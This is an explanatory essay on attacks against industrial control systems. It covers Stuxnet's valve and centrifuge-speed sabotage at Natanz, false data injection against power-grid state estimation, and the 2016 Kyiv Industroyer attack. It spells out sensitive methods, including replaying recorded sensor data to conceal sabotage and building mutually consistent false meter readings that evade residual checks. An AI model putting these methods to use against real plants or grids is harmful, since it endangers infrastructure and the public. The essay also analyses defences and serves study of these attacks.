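In November 2007 someone submitted a file to a public malware-scanning service, but no one recognised its purpose for years. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 paper by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, identified it as the oldest known version of Stuxnet. Symantec had already analysed the later version. The older one travelled inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, and it needed no internet connection. Someone could carry it into the plant on a USB stick, and once an engineer opened the file on an engineering workstation, the malware could pass to the controller. Langner thinks that contractors' laptops were the usual route, while Zetter reports that a Dutch mole installed it in the autumn of 2007.

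The malware first compared the labels of the valves and sensors in the controller's program with the layout of Natanz. If they matched, it picked the six most suitable of 18 possible cascades. It then waited about a month for the cascades to settle into steady operation, because the sensor readings it was about to record would pass for normal only if the plant was running normally at the time.

The recording lasted 21 seconds. Until then the malware had passed signals unchanged between the sensors, the controller's legitimate program and the valves. Now it cut the connection and played the recording to the program in a loop. The program kept making its usual decisions, but from old readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operator screens took their data from the same controller, so they showed the recording too, as did any alarm software that relied on it. According to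 Symantec, the malware also blocked changes to the valves, so staff could not easily have intervened even if they had become suspicious.

While the recording played, the malware closed the isolation valves on 110 of the cascade's 164 centrifuges. It left all the valves open at the stage where gas entered and closed all those in the stages at the two ends. Gas kept flowing in and had almost no way out, so the pressure rose.

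The exhaust valves should have opened at this point. Their pressure controllers worked independently of the main controller's program, but the main controller could change their settings. Langner assumes, though he is not certain, that the malware altered the sensors' calibration so that the pressure controllers always registered normal pressure.

The attack stopped when the pressure near the inlet reached several times its normal value, or after about two hours if it never did. The malware then opened most of the cascade's other valves, which probably emptied the gas into the dump system. After a few more minutes it returned control and waited for the next opportunity. Staff who looked at the cascade afterwards would have found it working as before, perhaps with some broken centrifuges.

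The isolation valves worked as designed, cutting centrifuges off from their neighbours. This protects the cascade when one machine is damaged, but Stuxnet endangered the cascade by isolating 110 healthy machines. It also disabled the response to the dangerous pressure it had created. The reactor calculation treated the hazard and the failed response as independent events, but at Natanz the same software caused both.

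More sensors of the same kind would not have helped, since they would all have reported to the infected controller. A plain pressure gauge with its own wiring and alarm might have helped, because the malware could not have altered its reading. The recording only had to look familiar to staff and stay within the alarm limits, whereas false readings in a power grid may also have to pass a statistical test.

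The Institute for Science and International Security estimated the damage one attack could do in two cases. If the malware also closed the valves at the ends of the cascade's pipes, gas would accumulate throughout and could destroy all 54 centrifuges that were still open, or 30 of them if the inlet stage survived. If those end valves stayed open, the gas would settle into a new and fairly harmless flow, but the surge just after the isolation valves closed might still wreck up to 30 machines. The 110 isolated centrifuges were also at some risk, because the trapped gas may overheat if the isolation valves on a spinning machine stay shut for longer than the usual few minutes. These estimates are theoretical, and the Institute describes several of its calculations as preliminary.

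### The later version: changing the speed

A second version, compiled in June 2009, infected the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges. Each centrifuge has an electric motor, and the controller sets the motor's speed through a device called a frequency converter. These controllers were smaller than the ones in the cascade protection system. The new version still contained the code for the valve attack, but that code was switched off.

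It also spread much more aggressively, over local networks and USB sticks. It exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about and used stolen certificates to look like legitimate software. This spread made it far easier to notice, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, came across it in 2010.

The speed attack had two parts, about a month apart. In the first, the malware made the motors run about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes, which increases the force on the rotor wall. In the second, it slowed them almost to a standstill and then returned them to normal speed, over about 50 minutes. An IR-1 normally runs above certain critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates strongly, and the rotor can break each time it passes through one of them.

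The centrifuges may not have fully reached the commanded speeds. Albright and colleagues used the rate at which the converters change speed to calculate that the rotors would not quite have reached the commanded maximum in 15 minutes, although they might have broken anyway. They also thought the rotors might have slowed so gradually that they lost less than a fifth of their speed in the time allowed. Langner, by contrast, describes the centrifuges as coming nearly to a stop. The difference matters because a rotor that slows only a little passes through fewer critical speeds, or none.

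In this version, the speed attack suspended the controller's legitimate program, which normally read the actual speeds from the converters and stored them in memory for the monitoring software. With the program suspended, the memory kept the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, so staff would have expected a constant number on the screen. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. According to Albright and colleagues, the malware also switched off the converters' own warnings.

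*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's analysis of this version, concludes from the code that the malware was meant to reprogram controllers and hide the changes from the equipment's operator. But the concealment was weaker than before. Langner points out that an experienced engineer who examined the controller with ordinary diagnostic tools would sooner or later have found that its program stopped for up to an hour at a time. If the machines slowed as much as he thinks, anyone in the hall without ear protection could have heard the change.

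This version left the cascade protection system alone. When rotors broke, the vibration sensors would still have isolated them and the exhaust valves released the excess pressure. The protection may have saved centrifuges that a first breakage would otherwise have destroyed. It would also have made the losses look like the failures staff dealt with all the time.

### Sabotage that looked like wear

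Several features of the code would have made the damage hard to tell from ordinary breakdown. The earlier version picked a random starting point in each stage when it chose which centrifuges to isolate, so it did not affect the same machines every time. Both versions acted for a limited period, returned the plant to normal and then waited for weeks. Neither ran long enough to destroy a whole cascade, although the earlier one could have done so by keeping the valves shut.

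We can read that much from the code, but we have to infer the attackers' reasons. Langner gives the fullest account of them. He argues that the attackers wanted to shorten the centrifuges' lives without destroying them all at once. If hundreds of machines had suddenly been destroyed, Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly quickly. Sudden destruction would also have achieved little, because in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years and that destroying every operating centrifuge would not have delayed it longer. Slow attrition also had the advantage of making the engineers doubt their own competence.

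The argument is plausible, but other analysts read the same code differently. McDonald and colleagues note that the valve attack waited for the pressure to reach a level that could cause serious damage and even turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers took great care to avoid that outcome. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees with Langner that a limited attack would have kept staff from becoming suspicious, but it takes the change of method in 2009 as a sign that the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the valve attack had allowed.

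Langner instead thinks the change came from new people taking over the operation, who were less interested in secrecy and more interested in finding out what such weapons could do. Some of them, he thinks, may have seen benefits in the attack being discovered. The code contains no evidence of these motives, but McDonald and colleagues found that the two versions rest on different software platforms, probably written by different developers, which fits a change of personnel.

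*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, with most of that spent on the valve version. Langner reasons that the attackers must have built a working copy of a cascade and tested it with real uranium hexafluoride, because centrifuges full of gas respond to changes in pressure and speed quite differently from empty ones. The valve attack was also so intricate, in his view, that a small mistake would have made it useless or given it away.

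Zetter's reporting supports part of this, describing a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006 whose results persuaded President George W. Bush to authorise the operation. The figure of one half is much less certain, since Langner had no access to the budget. A cruder attack would also have needed testing, so not all the cost of a mock-up can be attributed to the disguise. Langner's more general point, that making sabotage look like wear takes far more knowledge of a plant than simply breaking it, does not depend on the exact share.

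### What inspectors saw

The IAEA's inspectors could not examine the controllers at Natanz, but they counted centrifuges and had cameras at the plant. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that the cameras recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in that time. Later estimates in Zetter (2011) range from 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges. Zetter explains that the inspectors had no right to ask why the machines were being removed, because their job was to track nuclear material, not equipment failures.

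Albright and colleagues arrived at the figure of about 1,000 by comparing the IAEA's quarterly reports. Most of the trouble was in A26, one of the plant's three units, which had 18 cascades.

| A26 cascades | Enriching | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
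| May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, but not all of these were necessarily broken. A thousand centrifuges make up about six cascades.

Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have failed anyway. At a failure rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,700 centrifuges would lose around 430 in six months, and Natanz probably would have lost fewer because many of its machines were not yet running. Stuxnet could therefore have caused considerably fewer than 1,000 failures.

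The case that Stuxnet caused the excess is circumstantial but fairly strong. The normal speed written into its code matches that of the IR-1 almost exactly, and the maximum speed is close to that at which the centrifuge's aluminium rotor would break apart. The timing also fits. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", or around mid-2009, when the number of A26 cascades enriching uranium began to fall. He denied that it had done any harm, but a few days later President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges. Because he had reason to deny it, his admission is good evidence of some damage, but it doesn't establish how many centrifuges were affected.

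The evidence that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge losses at Natanz has gaps. Albright and colleagues could not establish that the plant used the makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for, and even the IAEA did not know which ones were installed there. The neighbouring module, A24, showed no comparable damage, but it may have had different equipment, or Iran may have replaced its broken machines more quickly. A bad batch of centrifuges in A26 could also explain the losses, although it would be odd for defective machines to run for months before failing. Langner concedes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

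The evidence that the earlier version worked is even thinner. The Institute for Science and International Security found that up to 20% of centrifuges crashed when Natanz first began operating, close to the 18% of a cascade that a valve attack might destroy. But the malware attacked only six of a module's 18 cascades, so one attack would have destroyed at most about 6% of the module, and reaching 20% would have taken several. The Institute also mentions incompetent operation as an alternative explanation. It found that the plant used unusually large amounts of gas for its output in 2007 and again from late 2008, and that output per centrifuge fell sharply in the later period. Both findings are consistent with sabotage, but also with a new plant running badly. McDonald and colleagues say only that it is unknown whether this version succeeded.

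### Did it delay Iran?

Iran's production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, and stayed at the higher level afterwards. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, found the rate still steady a year later. According to PBS (2011), Iran had 5,184 centrifuges enriching by February 2011 and had made up the earlier loss of about 1,000.

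These figures are evidence that Stuxnet did not cripple enrichment, but they do not settle whether Iran would have produced more without it. Albright and colleagues noted that the plant still produced far less than its centrifuges should have, and that for much of 2010 it needed more gas to produce the same amount. In November 2010 Iran temporarily halted enrichment without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible, and nobody has answered the question.

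In its February 2011 update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, the Institute concluded that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme and slowed the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the growth of the stockpile. The report, as quoted by Dawn, also said that the breakages "rattled the Iranians" and used up part of a limited supply of replacements. Langner's figure of 5,000 spare machines suggests that the supply was less limited. If he is right, Iran could absorb the loss of a thousand centrifuges, and most of the two-year delay he claims would have to come from confusion and lost confidence, which inspection reports do not measure.

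Two academic articles from 2013 were more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and argued that the 2009 version had achieved little, was badly timed and might on balance have helped Iran, partly by prompting it to protect its nuclear sites better. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay accepted that the attack had caused physical damage but disputed the popular conclusion that computers now let the weak threaten the strong. He argued that Stuxnet had required the intelligence services, engineers and patience of powerful states, and had gained them only a marginal advantage.

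Langner agrees that Stuxnet needed a state's resources but disputes that later attacks will. In his view, the expense came from gathering intelligence on a secret plant, getting inside it and testing an attack that had to look accidental. Power stations and chemical plants use standard controllers from a handful of manufacturers, and an attacker who does not care about being noticed does not have to make the damage look accidental.

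## False data injection against power grid state estimation

Power grid readings are harder to fake convincingly than the ones Stuxnet replayed from a recording, because software in the control centre compares thousands of readings with one another and rejects those that do not fit. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker can evade this check by falsifying several readings so that they agree. They called the method false data injection. The evidence that it is a serious threat comes from mathematics and simulations, not from an incident.

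### How a control centre estimates the state of the grid

Operators must keep every line within its limits and ensure that the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line or generator. Kundur's lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, call a grid secure if it could lose a critical component and keep operating normally. Control-centre software checks this by simulating such losses one at a time, a process called contingency analysis. If the analysis shows that the grid is insecure, operators change generator output or take other preventive action.

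The simulation has to start from the present condition of the grid, which means the voltage at every bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and an angle, which is the position of its wave in the cycle. The angle was also what mattered in the Aurora test. The magnitudes and angles at all the buses make up the grid's state, from which the software can calculate the flow of power on every line.

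Most meters measure power flows rather than angles. Their readings contain errors and are taken at slightly different moments. Utilities therefore install more meters than the calculation needs, and the software looks for the state that best fits all the readings, a process called state estimation. According to Jolfaei and Kant's *On the Silent Perturbation of State Estimation in Smart Grid*, a control centre typically estimates some 10,000 quantities every few minutes.

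In its simplest form the relation between readings and state is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknown states, and e the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers, or matrix, that gives the readings that error-free meters would show for any state. Its entries depend on which buses are connected and on the electrical properties of the lines. This version is an approximation that treats all voltage magnitudes as equal, so that only the angles are unknown. The flow on a line is then the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance. The exact equations are nonlinear and harder to solve.

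The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the squared differences between the actual readings and the calculated readings, Hx̂, as small as possible in total. It gives more weight to accurate meters. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W holds the weights and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns exchanged.

### The test for bad readings

The residual, z − Hx̂, is what remains after the fit. Small meter errors leave a small residual, and a broken meter usually leaves a large one. In bad-data detection, the software compares the size of the residual with a threshold, which engineers set so that ordinary errors push the residual above it only rarely, for example 5% of the time. If the residual is too large, the software typically discards the reading that fits worst and estimates the state again.

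Three buses joined in a triangle are enough to show how the attack works. The reference bus has an angle of zero, and the other two have angles of x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.4. Each line has a reactance of 1. Meters on the three lines measure x1, x2 and x1 − x2, so they should read 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6.

If the first meter develops a fault and reads 1.3, no state fits all three readings, because 1.3 minus 0.4 is not 0.6. The least-squares calculation spreads the discrepancy over the three meters and estimates the state as (1.2, 0.5). Each reading is then 0.1 away from its calculated value, so the size of the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. If the meters' ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 5% threshold is about 0.10, and the software raises an alarm. It cannot identify the faulty meter, because there is only one more meter than unknowns.

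Suppose an attacker wants the first angle to appear as 1.3. The attacker raises the first reading to 1.3 and the third by the same amount, to 0.9. The three readings still agree, so the residual is zero.

| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meters correct | 1.0, 0.4, 0.6 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0 |
| One faulty meter | 1.3, 0.4, 0.6 | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.17 |
| Two falsified readings | 1.3, 0.4, 0.9 | (1.3, 0.4) | 0 |

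The attack distorts the estimate more than the fault does, yet it shows a smaller residual than ordinary operation, in which small errors always produce some residual. The test checks whether readings are consistent with one another, so false readings can pass if they are consistent.

### Why the residual does not change

Liu and colleagues showed that the same thing is possible in any grid that the linear equation describes. Let the attacker add a list of errors, a, to the readings, and choose a = Hc, where c is any change to the state. The matrix that turns readings into an estimate, (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, gives back exactly c when it is applied to Hc. So the new estimate is

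x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. If the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. In the triangle, c was (0.3, 0) and Hc was (0.3, 0, 0.3).

The false readings are exactly what the meters would have sent if the grid had been in the state x̂ + c, with the same small errors. Neither a better threshold nor any other test that uses only the residual can therefore detect them.

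Power engineers already knew that several bad readings could reinforce one another and make a good reading look like the worst, and they had developed methods for finding such groups. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out in an extended version of their paper that these methods all use the size of the residual to detect whether bad readings are present. The designers had relied on redundancy to protect against error, much as in two-out-of-three voting, but coordinated falsification is a deliberate common-cause failure.

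The extended version also covers attackers who cannot produce a perfect match. Ordinary readings usually fall somewhat below the threshold, so an attacker can add errors that nearly fit without exceeding it. The damage from these attacks is limited, but in the simulations it was greater in large grids than in small ones.

### How many meters it takes

An attacker who controls only some of the meters has to find a change c for which Hc is zero at all the others. Whether one exists depends on the layout of the grid and on which meters the attacker controls. Liu and colleagues proved that one always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough.

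They then ran simulations on five standard test grids from the engineering association IEEE, with 9 to 300 buses. The largest has 1,122 meters and 300 states, so the proof guarantees an attack only for someone who controls more than 822 meters, but in the simulations far fewer were enough. With 30% of the meters, chosen at random, an attack that introduced some error was possible about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid, but only about 10% of the time in the 118-bus grid. Success was almost certain with more than 40% of the meters in the 300-bus grid and more than 60% in the 118-bus grid.

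An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise could introduce an error in any of the five grids with four meters. An ordinary computer found a suitable set for the 300-bus grid in about a tenth of a second. The number is so low because most buses have few neighbours. In these models, each line has a meter at both ends and each bus has one for the power entering or leaving it. If a bus is connected by a single line, a change in its angle affects only the line's two meters and those of the two buses. Such an attack only makes the control centre attribute some of one bus's demand to its neighbour.

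An attacker needs to compromise more meters to put a chosen error into a chosen state. In the 300-bus grid, this took at most 27 meters if the attacker could disturb other states, and fewer than 40 if those states had to stay unchanged. The typical number was around ten. Falsifying ten states at once without changing any others took between 55 and 140 meters.

These are simulations of the linear model, and the smaller grids represent parts of the American Midwest's network in the early 1960s. The simulations show that the number of meters alone is not much of an obstacle. The attacker still has to know H, alter the right readings and get them past software that may use the exact equations.

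### Knowledge of the grid

Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows H, and suggested in 2009 that an intruder might obtain it from the control centre. By 2011 they were stressing how difficult this is, because the information is normally available only inside well-protected control centres and changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance or equipment fails. Jolfaei and Kant call an attack based on complete knowledge of H unrealistic. They propose that an attacker could instead use an approximate H and move the estimate in small steps, each within the tolerance of the test. They tried this on the 14-bus grid with demand patterns from New York.

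An attacker can also learn the necessary relations from past readings. In *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how much the attacker needs to learn, which depends on the loops in the network. The differences in angle around any closed loop must add up to zero, because the loop ends where it began. In the triangle, this means that the first reading minus the second must equal the third. Li and colleagues proved that, for meters on lines, the residual test in the linear model amounts to checking this rule for every loop. To be able to construct every undetectable attack, an attacker needs to know only the loops and the relative reactances of the lines in them. Lines that belong to no loop don't matter, and neither does the overall scale of the reactances.

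They also reconstructed this information from readings alone. On the 118-bus grid, their method recovered over 99% of the relevant relations when the noise in the readings was below about 6%, and about 91% at 10% noise, compared with 84% to 87% for earlier methods. For the exact, nonlinear equations, they succeeded only when the attacker also knew the grid's layout. Whether readings alone are enough for those equations is an open question.

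That result applies to an attacker who wants to be able to construct every possible attack. An attacker who wants only one, and can accept an occasional alarm, may need less. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), Islam, Kurban and colleagues simulated such an attacker on the 300-bus grid, using a year of demand data from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. Only 87 buses had sensors, and the attacker controlled between 10% and 100% of those. The attacker had no model of the grid, and trained neural networks on past readings from these sensors to produce false readings that looked genuine and roughly obeyed the laws of power flow.

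On average, the false readings passed the standard residual test about 83% of the time, even though the simulated control centre used the nonlinear equations. Overestimates and underestimates of demand together added up to 22% of total demand. This is a strong result for an attacker with so little information, but it falls well short of the invisibility that Liu and colleagues proved. Without an attack, the test gives a false alarm in about one hour in 20. Under attack, it would give an alarm in about one hour in six. Operators might not notice the difference in an afternoon, but they probably would over a week. The 83% excludes hours in which the estimation failed altogether, which staff would notice.

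### Access and the nonlinear equations

*Co-simulation for Cyber Security Analysis* (2017) lists three places where an attacker could change readings: the units that collect them at substations, the communications network, and the control-centre server that receives them. Many meters are in guarded substations, but an attacker may not have to reach each one. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) notes that a single unit usually gathers all the readings from a substation, and that many readings travel to control centres unencrypted.

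The nonlinear equations give the operator some advantage. In the linear model, Hc is the same whatever state the grid is in. In the nonlinear model, the false readings needed to avoid detection depend on the grid's current state, so an attacker needs to know roughly what the operator's estimate is. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) considers this information hard to obtain in practice.

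Teixeira and colleagues tested an attack on commercial control-centre software, using the 27-bus model grid that came with it. The software used the nonlinear equations, while the attacker used only the linear approximation and ignored the grid's current state. The attack aimed to falsify the flow on one line between two substations, and it changed seven readings from five substations to keep the data consistent.

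| Error added to the reading (MW) | Resulting shift in the software's estimate (MW) | Contingency warnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 10 |
| 150 | 152.3 | 27 |
| 200 | No estimate | No result |

When only the target reading was changed, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 MW. The coordinated attack raised no bad-data alarm at 150 MW, more than half of the line's nominal 260 MW. At 200 MW the software could not find an estimate. The attack's reliance on a linear approximation is therefore a weaker objection than it seems, at least for a small grid.

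The test also favored the attacker in other ways. The researchers changed the readings directly in the software's database, and they knew the grid's layout and which readings the software treated as fixed. The rising number of contingency warnings might push operators into unnecessary corrective action, as Teixeira and colleagues feared, or it might make them suspicious of the data.

### From a wrong estimate to an overloaded line

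A wrong estimate causes physical harm only if it leads to a wrong action. Control centres use the estimate to decide how much each generator should produce. Earlier studies had found that an attacker could make a busy line appear to have spare capacity, so that the software would send more power through it and overload it.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* that earlier studies modelled the control centre too simply. Modern grids typically follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits if it loses any one component. Operators therefore leave spare capacity on the lines. In a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid at peak demand, the most heavily loaded component carried about 77% of its rating. An attack designed with the simpler model was predicted to overload that component but did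 not change its actual flow.

The researchers then assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the control centre's software, limits and costs. Even so, they found no attack that overloaded a line while the rest of the grid was intact. Attacks could overload 8 of the 25 components they targeted, mostly by less than 10%, but only if another particular component was already out of service. One of these attacks required control of the readings at more than 800 buses, almost half the grid, whereas making an estimate wrong without causing an overload may take only four meters.

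This is the best argument against treating false data injection as an urgent threat, but it does not show that the attacks are harmless. In one simulation, the control centre's contingency analysis found no problem, although the loss of one line would actually have pushed another to 112% of its limit. The attack had removed the safety margin without the operators' knowledge. Chu and colleagues are reassured by how unlikely it is that the right line would fail at the right time. That holds for random faults, but an intruder who can open a breaker can choose when the line fails. Chu and colleagues reply that such an intruder could black out the grid by tripping several lines, without false data. This is convincing for an attacker who wants a blackout, but less so for one who wants the damage to look like an accident, as at Natanz.

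A year earlier, the same researchers had given their work a different emphasis, presenting overloads after an outage as evidence that the grid was vulnerable (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*). Both papers deal with overloads on one synthetic grid. False readings might also shift electricity prices or raise operating costs, even without overloading a line.

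### Protecting meters and measuring angles directly

The most direct defence is to make some readings impossible to falsify. In the triangle, suppose the attacker cannot alter the readings from the first two meters. These meters measure x1 and x2 directly, so the attacker cannot shift either angle without detection unless they change a protected reading. Falsifying the third reading produces a residual and triggers an alarm. Protecting only the first meter is not enough, because the attacker can shift x2 by changing the other two readings.

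Jolfaei and Kant credit Bobba and co-authors with the general rule that the operator has to protect a basic set of meters, enough to determine the whole state by themselves. This is both necessary and sufficient if the operator cannot independently check any of the states. A basic set contains as many meters as there are states, or about 300 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid. Utilities that cannot afford this can start with the readings that are easiest to falsify. In the grid that Teixeira and colleagues studied, an attacker could falsify any one of about a third of the readings by changing only three or four in total, while others would have required changing more than 20 or were fully protected. Installing every possible additional meter raised the number of readings an attacker had to change, but every reading that had been open to attack remained so.

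Jolfaei and Kant doubt that any meter can be absolutely secure. Encryption and authentication can stop an attacker from changing a reading on its way to the control centre, but they can't stop one who controls the meter or the server that receives the reading.

Phasor measurement units offer an independent check. They use GPS time signals to measure voltage angles at distant places simultaneously, usually 30 or 60 times a second. A trustworthy unit measures one of the unknown states directly, so an attacker cannot shift the estimate of that state without contradicting the measurement. If a grid has only just enough meters to determine its state, every set of readings fits some state perfectly and the residual is always zero. Adding phasor measurement units can provide the missing redundancy.

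A phasor measurement unit is also a networked instrument, and its readings help only if the attacker cannot change them. Islam and colleagues assumed that each of their 87 sensor sites had a unit and that an attacker who took over a site also controlled its unit, and the attack still succeeded most of the time.

### Changing the lines

Operators can also use a moving-target defence, in which they deliberately change the reactance of some lines. The control centre updates H with the new values, while the attacker goes on using the old ones.

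In the triangle, suppose the operator changes the line between the first two buses so that it carries 20% more power for the same difference in angle. Its true reading rises from 0.6 to 0.72. The attacker, unaware of this, again adds 0.3 to the first and third readings, which become 1.3 and 1.02. The third should now be 1.2 × (1.3 − 0.4), or 1.08, so the readings no longer agree, but the residual is only about 0.03, well below the alarm threshold of about 0.10. The attacker would have to shift the angle by about 1.0 before the alarm sounded, so the defence limits the size of an undetected attack but does not prevent smaller ones.

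Some attacks still work after an operator changes the reactance of a line. If the attacker adds 0.3 to the first and second readings, both angles appear to rise together and the flow between them does not change, so the reactance of the line between them is irrelevant. Teixeira and colleagues proved more generally that an attack remains valid if the line changes do not affect the flow readings that the attacker has falsified. An operator would therefore have to change lines in the part of the grid under attack, without knowing which part that is.

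Li and colleagues add that the changes must alter the loops or the relative reactances within them. Raising the reactance of every line in the triangle by 20% would accomplish nothing, because the differences around the loop would still cancel in the same proportions. The researchers also recommend protecting or withholding some line-flow data so that outsiders cannot reconstruct the loops from past readings.

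### Looking beyond the residual

Operators can still check false readings that are perfectly consistent at one moment against other information. Chu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual changes in demand, because the attacks they studied move apparent demand from one place to another. Jolfaei and Kant propose comparing residuals statistically over time to catch the slow drift they describe. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a detector that uses the known layout of the grid's loops to expose attacks learned from data. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a neural network that accounts for the grid's physics when estimating its state. Its tests include attacks designed to reproduce the normal pattern of residuals.

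Islam and colleagues compared ten machine-learning detectors. Adding physical checks helped greatly against older attacks. One such attack escaped a standard neural network 90% of the time, but escaped a version that also checked the power-flow equations only 12% of the time. The new attack escaped the ten detectors 84% of the time on average, and the best of them 74% of the time, even though the training data included examples of it. The detectors allowed false alarms in about 5% of hours. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms, a trade-off engineers also face with relays.

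### The record of real attacks

None of these studies identifies a confirmed attack of this kind on a working grid. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful attack would not set off a bad-data alarm. Staff would have to discover it another way, such as by comparing the control centre's data with records kept at the substations. The documented cases of false data in industrial attacks are simpler, such as the recording at Natanz and the falsified operator screens at US water utilities in 2026.

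In 2009 Liu and colleagues warned of possible "catastrophic impacts", but in 2011 they concluded that the attacks were strictly limited by practical constraints and posed no immediate threat to power grids. They noted that people usually take part in the decisions and that experienced operators might notice something odd. Teixeira and colleagues had argued in 2010 that an attacker with enough access and knowledge to deceive the estimator could most likely do more damage in other ways. The intruders who blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015 opened the breakers through the utilities' control systems, without needing to deceive an estimator.

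## The 2016 Kyiv blackout and the attempt to disable protective relays

Around midnight on 17 December 2016, malware opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, where high-voltage lines meet to supply the city. About a fifth of the capital lost power. In the December 2015 attack, intruders had operated breakers themselves, but this time the malware did it at a preset hour. *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, by Salazar, Castro and colleagues, describes the malware as the first known industrial malware to target a power grid.

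Staff closed the breakers by hand and restored power in just over an hour, whereas the 2015 outages had lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The second attack therefore seemed less serious, but the attackers had also brought a tool for disabling protective relays. In 2019 Joe Slowik, an analyst at the US industrial security company Dragos, argued that the blackout was only the first step, and that the attackers wanted to cause damage when staff restored power.

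### How the attackers reached the breakers

In June 2017, two security companies described the malware, which ESET called Industroyer and Dragos called CRASHOVERRIDE. In *Win32/Industroyer*, ESET's analyst Cherepanov (2017) thought it very probable that the malware had caused the blackout but could not confirm it. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* stated outright that the attackers had used the malware in Ukraine that night.

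In *Anatomy of an attack*, Slowik (2018) reconstructed the intrusion from logs and files recovered from the victim's network. The intruders may have got in with a phishing email as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout, and they were in the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they took over a computer that gave them access to the control network. On 12 December they moved to database servers connected to much of the rest of the network, and tried a single administrator password on more than 100 machines. They used stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools for nearly all of this, and Slowik thinks even a junior security tester would have recognised the methods.

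The malware consisted of a launcher, which had a built-in start time, and separate modules for four communication standards that grid equipment uses. Most modules first shut down or blocked the utility's own control program, so that staff could not countermand their commands, and then ordered breakers to open. One or two hours later, depending on the version, the launcher started a wiper, a module that erased files describing how the substation's equipment was configured and left the computer unable to restart. Salazar and colleagues point out that losing those files could make it impossible to operate the breakers remotely.

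One copy of the launcher was set to start on 20 December. The developers had compiled its attack module before the first outage, so they had planned a second round from the beginning. The module combined two of the others, which Slowik suggests may have been a way around an interlock, a safeguard against electric arcs that stops certain switches from opening while the circuit breaker is closed.

### The tool for disabling relays

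The relay tool was a separate program that targeted one family of Siemens relays. According to Cherepanov, it exploited a flaw that makes a relay stop responding until someone restarts it by hand. MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, says the tool was meant to put the relay into the mode it normally uses to receive new software. In that mode the relay no longer performs its protective functions.

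Engineers need such a mode, and it is safe enough when they choose when to use it and arrange other protection in the meantime. Siemens had released a fix for the flaw in 2015, but utilities update relays slowly, and Slowik considers a year a short time for this kind of equipment.

The tool failed because it handled addresses incorrectly, so its messages went to the wrong places and never reached the relays. Its developers had also written the list of targets into the program, so whoever ran it could not correct the mistake on the spot. A trial against a single relay on a test network would probably have exposed the error.

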